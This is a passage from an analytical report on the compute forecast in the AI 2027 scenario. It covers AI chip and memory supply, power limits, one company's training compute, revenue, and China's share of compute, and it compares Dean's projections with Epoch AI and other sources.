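| 1.65 | 25 million | 59 million | 100 million |
| 2.0 | 44 million | 106 million | 160 million |

The stock at the end of 2027 thus varies by a factor of more than two, but the date at which the world reaches a given stock varies much less. If performance per unit of area keeps growing 1.35 times a year, the world would reach 100 million H100e around the middle of 2028 with packaging growing 1.4 times a year, and around the middle of 2027 with packaging growing 2.0 times a year. An error of this size in the packaging rate moves a scenario's timeline by about six months.

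However, the low case is easier to reach than the high case, because it needs only one of the two industries to grow more slowly than Dean expects, while the high case needs both to grow faster. If packaging alone slows to 1.4, output slows with it, and the stock ends at 68 million. If packaging alone speeds up to 2.0, output doesn't change, because HBM still grows at 1.65 and TSMC cannot finish chips without memory. His central estimate therefore has more room for error below it than above it.

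A late slowdown would reduce the projected stock of AI chips less than slow growth throughout. If the chip area produced each year followed Dean's table until 2026 and then stayed flat in 2027, the stock would still reach about 81 million H100e, because factories would keep producing at their 2026 level and the chips would be better.

### Ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the largest single training run that each scarce input would permit by 2030, rather than how many chips the world would have. It then compared these limits with the trend in training compute, which had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

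| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

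For power, the study first works out how much a run on trend would need. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts for each H100 once cooling and other equipment are included. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, training to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic (another factor of two), and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

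27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

It then estimates the supply. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15 per cent a year would bring them to about 90 by 2030. Other uses would need about 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one run, it could use 8 gigawatts. The trend therefore fits just under the central estimate.

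Epoch AI bases its ceiling for chips on much of the same evidence as Dean's forecast, including TSMC's planned growth of 60 per cent a year. It assumes that production grows by between 30 and 100 per cent a year, that each year's new chips are 44 per cent faster than the previous year's, and that the largest training run gets about a quarter of the world's stock. The median result is 100 million H100e, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. A run that followed the current trend would need only about 20 million.

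Epoch AI's 100 million H100e is what a single developer could use for one run in 2030, while Dean's 100 million is the whole world's stock at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figure implies a world stock of nearly 400 million. If chip output continues to grow after 2027 at the slower rate that Dean expects, the world will have about 360 million at the end of 2029, so the two methods roughly agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same company announcements and Epoch AI thanks Dean for help with its study.

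Data and latency constrain growth less. Epoch AI estimates that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, that is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP to train. That is below the trend for 2030. Images and video could roughly double the supply of data, and developers can also train on the same data several times. Epoch AI leaves out AI-generated text, which might extend the supply much further. The resulting range is very wide, and at its lower end the trend would stop before 2030.

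Latency is the delay while data passes through a model's layers and chips wait for one another's results. Developers can process many tokens at once to make up for it, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the model little. A bigger model has more layers and needs more batches in sequence, so at some point a training run cannot finish in a reasonable time. Epoch AI places that point at least ten times above the trend for 2030.

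It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chips. It also argued that power would be easier to expand than chip supply, because many companies can build power stations, while advanced packaging depends largely on TSMC. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run requires.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, builds on this work. It concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. It projects that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts and that American power projects can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also estimates that chip production could support 100,000 times the compute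 of GPT-4 by 2030, which is about twice Epoch AI's median of 45,000 times but within Epoch AI's range.

The review is less clear about how much growth to expect. Its summary gives a 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030, while its main text states that growth of five times a year would give an increase of about 3,000-fold. At that rate, a 125-fold increase takes three years and a 3,000-fold increase takes five. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also finds that existing trends can continue until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood and a shortage of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

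### Packaging eased and memory tightened

Dean was right that packaging and memory, not wafers, would limit production at first. The four largest designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, but its *AI chip components* also counts advanced wafers as a bottleneck and describes wafers, packaging and HBM as scarce since 2023. This is compatible with the 12 per cent figure because all of TSMC's customers compete for the same production lines, so AI companies have to outbid other buyers to get more wafers.

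Spending gives a rough check on how fast packaging expanded. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that the four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Packaging's share of this spending fell from 19 per cent at the start of 2024 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. If the share fell steadily, spending on packaging about doubled in 2025, in line with Dean's assumption before his deduction for difficulty. Spending reflects prices as well as volume, so the number of packaged chips may have grown more slowly.

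Individual suppliers can still expand quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Dean expected the industry's total chip area to take a year to grow that much. But one company can grow this fast by taking packaging capacity from others, so the jump is weak evidence of how fast the industry as a whole is growing.

Spending on memory grew faster than spending on packaging. HBM rose from 52 to 63 per cent of component spending over the same two years and accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in 2025. In 2026 the shortage spread to ordinary computer memory (DRAM). Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that DRAM contract prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second. He calls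 this the most severe repricing in the memory industry's history.

The two markets are connected because HBM is stacked DRAM. The three large memory makers have been shifting most of their wafer capacity to HBM and other server products, which leaves less for phones and ordinary computers. High DRAM prices are therefore partly a sign that HBM production is growing fast. But once the memory makers have switched most of their existing lines, they can add much more HBM only by building new factories, and Matsuoka expects meaningful new capacity only in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix's management has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

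The timing matters for Dean's forecast because so much of his stock comes from 2027. Until then, the shortage may affect the price of chips more than their number. Matsuoka models two cases, both starting from a cost of about $1.5 billion for a leading training run in 2026. If memory prices return to normal from 2028, the hardware cost of a given amount of compute falls by 25 per cent a year, and a leading run costs $18 billion by 2030. If memory prices stay high until 2030, the hardware cost falls by only 10 per cent a year, and the run costs $38 billion.

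Dean expected the cost of owning one H100e to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. At Matsuoka's slower rate, it would fall only to about $20,000, and the 60 million H100e projected for 2027 would cost $1.2 trillion instead of $900 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* noted in May 2026 that spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Expensive memory could therefore lead companies to buy fewer chips than TSMC can package.

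On this evidence, memory was the chip input in shortest supply in 2026. The shortage had not slowed growth below Dean's projection, since new computing capacity was still growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The case for a lasting shortage is less certain, because it depends on when the new factories open and on warnings from a company that benefits when customers expect high prices and sign long contracts.

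### Whether power is the real limit

Factories can also produce more chips than data centres can run. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI thought companies could probably obtain the chips and the money but might not find the power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Matsuoka, who writes mainly about the memory shortage, also says nearly all data-centre sites are short of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, says energy is unlikely to limit compute before the end of the decade.

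Dean calculates how much power his projected chips would need but does not let power limit their number. He projects that AI data centres will draw 62 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2027, with about 50 of those in the United States, or about 3.5 per cent of total American generating capacity. Most of that capacity already serves other customers, so the small percentage does not show that the demand would be easy to meet. Epoch AI's 2024 study subtracted other uses of data centres and estimated that only 30 gigawatts would be available for AI in the United States in 2030. If that estimate is right, companies could not run all of Dean's American chips even in 2030.

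Epoch AI called its estimate conservative because it relied on the growth electricity companies were then planning. Epoch AI also described obstacles to faster growth. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new US power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Transformers could take two years to arrive, and transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete. A company can avoid part of this delay by generating power on site.

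Companies have so far kept finding power for their largest projects. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Dean's projected total grows more slowly, doubling about once a year from 15 gigawatts in 2025. But the owner of a record-breaking site can choose the best location in the country, while the industry as a whole also has to use worse ones, so record sites are weaker evidence about whether the whole industry can find enough power.

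The location of data centres matters because power grids are regional. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each region's projected data-centre electricity demand in 2030 by its generating capacity. They treat a ratio above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. The projected ratio is close to 0.5 in Ireland, above 0.25 in Oregon, and near 0.25 in Virginia, which has the largest cluster of American data centres. In Texas it is below 0.10. The model assumes that companies expand their sites by only 15 to 35 per cent a year, far less than the recent growth in AI capacity, so the true strain could be greater. But companies could reduce the strain by moving new projects to places like Texas.

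Either power or memory could become the main limit in 2027, depending on which expands more slowly. For Dean's forecast to hold, data centres would have to add about 33 gigawatts that year, about 27 of them in the United States. The country has built at about that speed before, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, but in 2027 almost all of a similar expansion would have to go to AI.

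## How do forecasters get from the world's chips to one company's training run?

The world stock of AI chips limits what all developers can do together, but a scenario also needs the compute behind each model. Dean works down to it by multiplication. He takes the stock during the training period, the share of it that the leading company uses, and the fraction of that share which goes to training. This gives the number of H100e working on the model. Chip speed, utilisation and time then convert chips into FLOP:

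training compute = world stock × company's share × fraction for training × 10^15 FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

For Agent-1 and Agent-2, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Agent-1 (Jul 2025 to Feb 2026) | Agent-2 (Apr 2026 to Mar 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million H100e | 38 million H100e |
| Company's share | 9%, or 1.62 million | 14%, or 5.3 million |
| Fraction for training | 40%, or 650,000 | 36%, or 1.9 million |
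| Time | 8 months, or 2.1 × 10^7 seconds | 12 months, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds |
| Result at 30% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Result at 40% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP |

Dean publishes 4 × 10^27 for Agent-1 and 2 × 10^28 for Agent-2. The same calculation gives about 10^28 each for the further training behind Agent-3 and Agent-4, which matches Dean's figures. The match is worse for Agent-0, where the calculation gives 1.5 × 10^27 and Dean has 10^27.

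The table shows two utilisation rates because Dean uses both. He assumes 40 per cent in the caption to his chart of the leading company's growth, and 30 per cent in his table of how the company uses its compute. The higher rate makes every run a third larger, which is how much the company's compute grows in about three months of his forecast. Agent-1's published size is closer to the result at 30 per cent. Agent-2's is consistent with both rates, since 1.8 and 2.4 both round to 2.

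Commenting as romeo on the forum LessWrong, Dean also gives a rule of thumb that one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 10^21 FLOP a month. At that rate, Agent-1's 650,000 H100e would perform 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months. He warns there that chip names can be misleading. A GB200 combines two B200 chips with an ordinary processor, but one news article used the two names interchangeably, a mistake that can double or halve a chip count.

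Utilisation depends on the type of training, and this makes more difference than whether a forecaster assumes 30 or 40 per cent. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training improves it at particular tasks. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Generating the attempts uses chips inefficiently. For 2024, Dean assumes 35 per cent utilisation in pre-training and 20 per cent in post-training. He also expects post-training to grow from 40 per cent of training compute in 2024 to 95 per cent in late 2027. At those rates, average utilisation would fall to 21 per cent, and Agent-4's extra training would be about 30 per cent smaller than he projects.

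*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes even lower rates for two Chinese companies. The main text gives 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume these companies use Nvidia's H800, which has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100, so an American company would probably achieve somewhat higher rates.

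Dean's number of chips per run looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, from late 2025, extends the trend in training runs and projects that in two years the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100e. Dean's method gives 2.3 million for Agent-3 and 2.9 million for Agent-4. His training periods are more unusual. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025, for 90 to 165 days. If Agent-2 trained for four months instead of twelve on the same chips, it would use only 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Dean uses the longer period because OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 almost continuously, adding data that earlier versions produced.

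### Why the leading company's share was expected to rise

Dean uses OpenAI as the model for his leading company. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $5.4 billion on compute in 2024. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that is enough to rent about 246,000 H100s all year, and Dean uses 250,000. Because OpenAI's use was growing, he estimates 460,000 by December, or about 5 per cent of the world's 8.5 million H100e. His estimate lies between Epoch AI's two later estimates for that date.

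Dean projects who will own new chips by starting with announced spending. Microsoft, for example, planned to spend $80 billion on AI in 2025. Dean assumes that 70 per cent of this will buy AI servers, up from 55 per cent in 2024, at $23,000 per H100e. Microsoft would then gain 2.4 million H100e. The same calculation for Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI brings the total for the five companies to 9.7 million. But Dean expects the whole world to produce only 11 million H100e that year, so everyone else, including all of China, would have to share 1.3 million. The five companies' share of output would rise from about 65 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025. Either their money would buy fewer chips than Dean assumes, or factories would have to make more than he expects.

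Because OpenAI rents its chips, Dean projects use separately from ownership. He expects the share of the world's compute that OpenAI uses to rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027. He expects each of the two or three largest developers to reach 15 to 20 per cent. Growing revenue lets them rent more, and Microsoft builds more data centres to serve OpenAI, which raises Microsoft's share of the world's chips from 13 to 18 per cent. From late 2026 the leading company also builds its own data centres, spending about $90 billion to obtain 6 per cent of the world's compute.

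Most of the leader's gain comes from the shares of smaller companies. Those in the United States fall from 23 to 11 per cent of world use, and those in the rest of the world, apart from China, fall from 18 to 11 per cent. Google can expand its AI development by reassigning chips it already owns. Dean estimates that in 2024 only about 30 per cent of Google's AI chips worked on advanced general-purpose AI. He expects that fraction to reach 90 per cent by the end of 2027, which would raise Google's AI development from 6 to 16 per cent of world compute even though its share of chip ownership falls.

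A growing share of a growing stock makes the leader's compute grow faster than either:

2.25 (world stock) × 1.5 (leader's share) ≈ 3.4 times a year

Over three years this multiplies the leader's compute by about 40. If its share stayed at 5 per cent, the leader would have 5 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 20 million. Elsewhere, Dean puts the share's growth at 1.4 times a year, which would give total growth of 3.15 times a year and a 31-fold increase over three years. A rise from 5 per cent to 15 to 20 per cent requires growth of 1.44 to 1.59 times a year, so 1.5 fits better.

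By 2026, there was good evidence for the direction of this forecast. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. At the growth rates Epoch AI gives for 2025, OpenAI's share rises by a third each year, which is slower than Dean's factor of 1.5. A share that started at 5 per cent and grew by a third each year would reach 12 per cent after three years.

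Dean labels the share projection as relatively independent of the scenario. He expects a lead to compound because the leading company earns more money to buy chips and because its AI systems speed up its research. The second reason assumes the automation that AI 2027 describes, so the projection still depends partly on the scenario. He says the figures for the single leader have relatively high uncertainty.

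### How the company divides its compute

The fraction spent on training comes from a broader breakdown of how the leading company uses its compute. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess. The 2027 columns are based on the scenario's "race" ending.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
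| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average total (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Synthetic data is training material that AI models generate. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, then grade the attempts and train on the best. For 2024, Dean imagines GPT-4o processing 500 trillion tokens in this way to yield 30 trillion good ones.

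Dean checks the customers' share of compute against OpenAI's known traffic. In 2024 that share corresponds to about 75,000 H100s, which could process about 2 trillion tokens a day at 10 per cent utilisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes that traffic tripled by mid-year, then quadrupled as OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer. Including the text that users send in, his traffic estimate also averages about 2 trillion tokens a day. The check supports the rough scale, though the two multipliers are his guesses.

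The monitoring figure for late 2027 does not follow from his stated rule. He assumes that a model that uses a tenth of the main model's compute checks half of all traffic, so monitoring takes a twentieth of the compute for customers and AI researchers combined. That gives 2 per cent in 2024, as in the table, but only 1 per cent in late 2027, where the table has 4.

Compute for experiments changes most, growing from about 10,000 H100e in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027. That is a 500-fold increase, compared with 30-fold for training runs. Experiments need this much compute because automated researchers produce more ideas than the company has chips to test. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses 25 per cent of its compute for experiments in June 2027 and chooses continuous reinforcement learning over new giant training runs.

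Training compute therefore rises only from about 2 million to 3 million H100e in 2027, while total compute doubles. Security is one reason, because spreading a run over more sites would mean copying the weights to more places. The share of compute that serves customers falls because the company keeps its best models for its own research.

All of this assumes that AI systems can already do most of the research. If they cannot, the company has little reason to move so many chips to experiments or to hold back products. The 35 per cent follows from the automation in AI 2027, so it is not evidence that the automation will happen. Slower automation could make training runs larger. If the company kept 40 per cent of its compute for training until the end of 2027, the run behind Agent-4 would be twice as large as Dean projects.

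The 2024 starting point is also doubtful. Dean supports his 40 per cent figure for training with two workloads, a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on another 100,000 for two and a half months. Together these would fill only 22 per cent of the year's chip time.

OpenAI's spending suggests an even lower share. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. The final training runs for its released models cost about $500 million, or 7 per cent of the total. If Agent-1 received 7 per cent of OpenBrain's compute instead of 40, its training would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, not much more than that of xAI's Grok 4.

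Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller companies that disclosed their spending before going public. Final training runs took about 23 per cent of research and training spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 10 per cent at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Dean's training row covers all training runs and could include some of that spending, so 7 per cent is too low to replace the row's figure directly. Final runs also tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

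Dean's 4 per cent for experiments is harder to defend. The reports that Epoch AI used list research compute separately from training, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $2 billion on it in 2024, more than a quarter of the total. We don't know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training, and the $2 billion depends on an assumption about how the company spread the expense over several years. But if experiments already used about a quarter of OpenAI's compute, an increase to 35 per cent by late 2027 would be modest. The company in Dean's forecast would then gain much less experimental capacity from reallocating its chips, and would depend more on buying new ones.

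The fraction also changes from one model to the next. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains. The largest training run can therefore shrink even while a fleet grows quickly.

### Whether revenue can pay for the chips

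Dean projects that the leading company's revenue will roughly triple each year. He gives two sets of compute costs, one in his section on finances and the other alongside his breakdown of how compute is divided. The second set's figure for 2027 is the sum of that year's four quarterly figures.

| Year | Revenue | Compute cost (finances) | Compute cost (division of use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | $5.4 billion |
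| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | $120 billion |

Costs rise more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more compute every year. If compute grows 3.4 times a year and performance per dollar 1.4 times, spending grows about 2.4 times. The first cost series follows this fairly closely. The second implies that the price of an hour on one H100e rises from 86 cents in 2026 to $1.30 in early 2027. Dean expects competition for chips to slow the improvement in performance per dollar in 2027, but he still projects a gain of 1.2 times, so the first series fits his assumptions better. However, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

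In the first series, revenue from 2024 to 2026 totals $63 billion and compute costs total $62 billion. This leaves almost nothing for salaries and other expenses, so OpenBrain needs investors until at least 2027. It needs them more if revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, the figure in the text of AI 2027, rather than Dean's $45 billion. Someone must also pay for the hardware in advance. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026, but the chips and data centres it uses are worth $200 billion. The cloud companies that own most of them have to believe that OpenBrain will still be paying rent several years later.

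The revenue forecast draws on work by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* finds that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in annual revenue has fallen by 40 per cent per decade. It then sketches how OpenAI could reach that level by mid-2027. Consumer revenue grows from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion a year, and business software from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. Revenue from agents, AI systems that do whole jobs with little supervision, grows from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, a 125-fold increase.

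Even this ambitious sketch falls short of Dean's figure of $140 billion for 2027. If annualised revenue is $100 billion in the middle of the year and triples annually, the company's revenue for the calendar year is about $105 billion. Growth would have to speed up further in the second half to reach Dean's figure. Without revenue from agents, FutureSearch's total is $32 billion a year, less than a third of the projected compute cost.

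Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found seven American companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within a decade during the past fifty years, and none that had done so within three years. Dean's company does it in two years. OpenAI was then projecting revenue of $13 billion in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.3 in 2026 and doubling in 2027 to about $60 billion. A company with that revenue and Dean's compute bill would have to raise $40 billion from investors in 2027 before paying any staff.

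Dean, writing as romeo on LessWrong, answered critics of the revenue figure. He agreed that $140 billion would be a poor median forecast for the real world in 2027, but defended it as a forecast that assumes the scenario's AI systems exist. Under that assumption, he thought it might even be too low. He also pointed out that OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so its revenue should be compared with the best performer's and not only with OpenAI's.

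This is a fair defence of the story's consistency, but it makes the funding circular. The company needs the revenue to buy the compute, the compute to build capable agents, and the agents to earn the revenue. Investors can solve this by providing money before the revenue arrives. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Revenue can also grow fast from a large base. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The story's funding is therefore more plausible for 2026 than for 2027, when costs of $100 billion a year require either huge sales of agents or lenders who expect such sales soon.

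### Power for one company

The leading company's chips draw about 10 gigawatts in December 2027, or about 0.8 per cent of American generating capacity. Dean gets this figure by assuming that the data-centre power needed for one H100e falls from 1,000 watts in 2024 to 550 in 2027, because Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt. A fleet of 15 to 20 million H100e would then need 8 to 11 gigawatts.

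Dean's figure for watts per chip may be too low. He uses 750 watts per H100e for 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year implies about 1,090. If the same proportional gap held in 2027, his leading company would need 12 to 16 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity that year, so a company on this scale is within the industry's plans.

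Forecasts for the whole country differ more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, while Dean expects 50. Under Epoch AI's forecast, a company drawing 10 gigawatts in the United States would use between a third and a half of the country's AI power. The leading company could still train models of the projected size, but it would need a much larger share of that power than Dean assumes.

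### Nesov and Dean on chip generations

The multiplication implies smooth growth, but companies buy chips in generations and build large training systems one at a time. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, tested the forecast by asking which chips a company could have installed by each date. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were just entering wide use in 2025. Rubin was due one and a half to two years later, and the larger Rubin Ultra about a year after that.

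Nesov started from a single site, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which he expected to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, drawing about 1 gigawatt. 500,000 of these chips equal 1.25 million H100e and could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. He put the limit for a training run in late 2026 at 10^28 FLOP, which would take 2 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. He thought training on Rubin chips would probably begin in 2027, and that runs later that year were very unlikely to exceed a range of 1 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP.

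Dean, replying as romeo, accepted nearly all of this. His forecast also had Rubin entering use in early 2027, and an early version of Agent-2 at 10^28 FLOP in late 2026. Nesov expected denser circuits and faster clocks to give Rubin twice Blackwell's performance, and Dean said that he had the same gain after adjusting for chip size. But Dean also expects Rubin to be 1.2 times as large as Blackwell, while Nesov thought that Nvidia's processor dies were already about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Dean therefore counts a Rubin chip as equal to 6 H100s, while Nesov's view implies 5. This difference hardly affects Dean's estimate of the world stock, which he calculates from performance per unit of area.

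They differed over what happens between chip generations. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 together use 4 × 10^28 FLOP by December 2027, the top of Nesov's range. Nesov argued that a company would reach that scale at some points, but would have less compute than the scenario requires for months at a time while it waited for Rubin data centres. It would also have a reason to buy fewer Rubin chips, to save money for the much better Rubin Ultra soon afterwards. That restraint would make it hard to expand quickly if the company suddenly wanted more compute.

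Dean had written the forecast before he knew Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, and he agreed that those plans gave companies a reason to pace their purchases. But he said the company would not wait at this point in the scenario, because it urgently needs chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers. The disagreement about run sizes in 2027 therefore depends on the pace of AI research. If automation is already tripling or quadrupling that pace, the company would lose a great deal of progress by waiting several months, so it will buy whatever is on sale. If not, Nesov's buyer has good reason to wait, and the largest runs grow in steps, with the next large increase coming in 2028.

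## How is the division of computing power between countries projected?

A forecaster has to decide what counts as Chinese compute before dividing the world's chips between countries. For example, a company in Beijing can train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean firm. China has three sources of compute: foreign chips it imports legally, foreign chips its companies smuggle in or rent abroad, and chips it makes itself. The evidence on legal imports is good, but the evidence on smuggled and rented chips is poor. AI 2027 needs the total because the race it describes depends on how much compute China can give to one developer.

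### China's share in AI 2027

Dean starts with who owned the world's chips at the end of 2024, when ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had about 9 per cent. Owners outside China and the United States had another 9 per cent. He adds half of that to China's share, because much of the hardware is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies use it or smuggle it into China. This brings China's share of use to about 14 per cent. He projects a share of 13 per cent for the end of 2027, and the scenario puts it at 12 per cent in mid-2026.

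The same calculation gives a lower figure for 2027. Dean expects the four companies' share to fall to 8 per cent and other countries' share to fall to 5 per cent, which would leave China with 10.5 per cent. The rest has to come from chips smuggled to other Chinese buyers. He expects smuggling to continue on a large scale because the United States enforces its export controls poorly. He also expects China's own factories to make large numbers of chips that are about three years behind Nvidia's.

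Dean does not model those factories. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that Dean's production section "basically completely ignores China". The objection is fair, since the section covers only TSMC and the foreign memory makers. A reply defended the conclusion, arguing that Huawei's new system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. On those figures, American companies would get eight to ten times as much new compute, leaving China with about a tenth of the combined total.

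Dean's second assumption matters even more to the race. He expects the Chinese state to merge its companies' work, raising the fraction of Chinese compute used for advanced AI to 90 per cent. He gives the 2024 fraction as 20 per cent in one place and 40 per cent in another. If it starts at 20 per cent, China's compute for advanced AI grows 50-fold in three years, from about 240,000 H100e to 12 million, while OpenBrain's grows 40-fold. Having more chips would by itself give China only about an 11-fold increase. If the fraction starts at 40 per cent, the total increase is 25-fold.

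### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest source to estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts them at 460,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Almost half of this comes from the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted sales in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models.

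In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which counts as one H100e. A January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case licences and capped shipments at half the number sent to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. By 11 May, officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

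Few of these chips reached China. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Nvidia had not delivered any by May, because Chinese companies held back after guidance from their own government. In July, the official account was still that H200 exports had been minimal. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper products in the quarter ending 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. If all that revenue came from H200s at $25,000 to $32,000 each, China bought between 75,000 and 96,000 of them, about a tenth of the number approved.

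Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At the same prices, they would cost at least $15 billion, so most of them cannot have come from that quarter's sales.

### Smuggled chips

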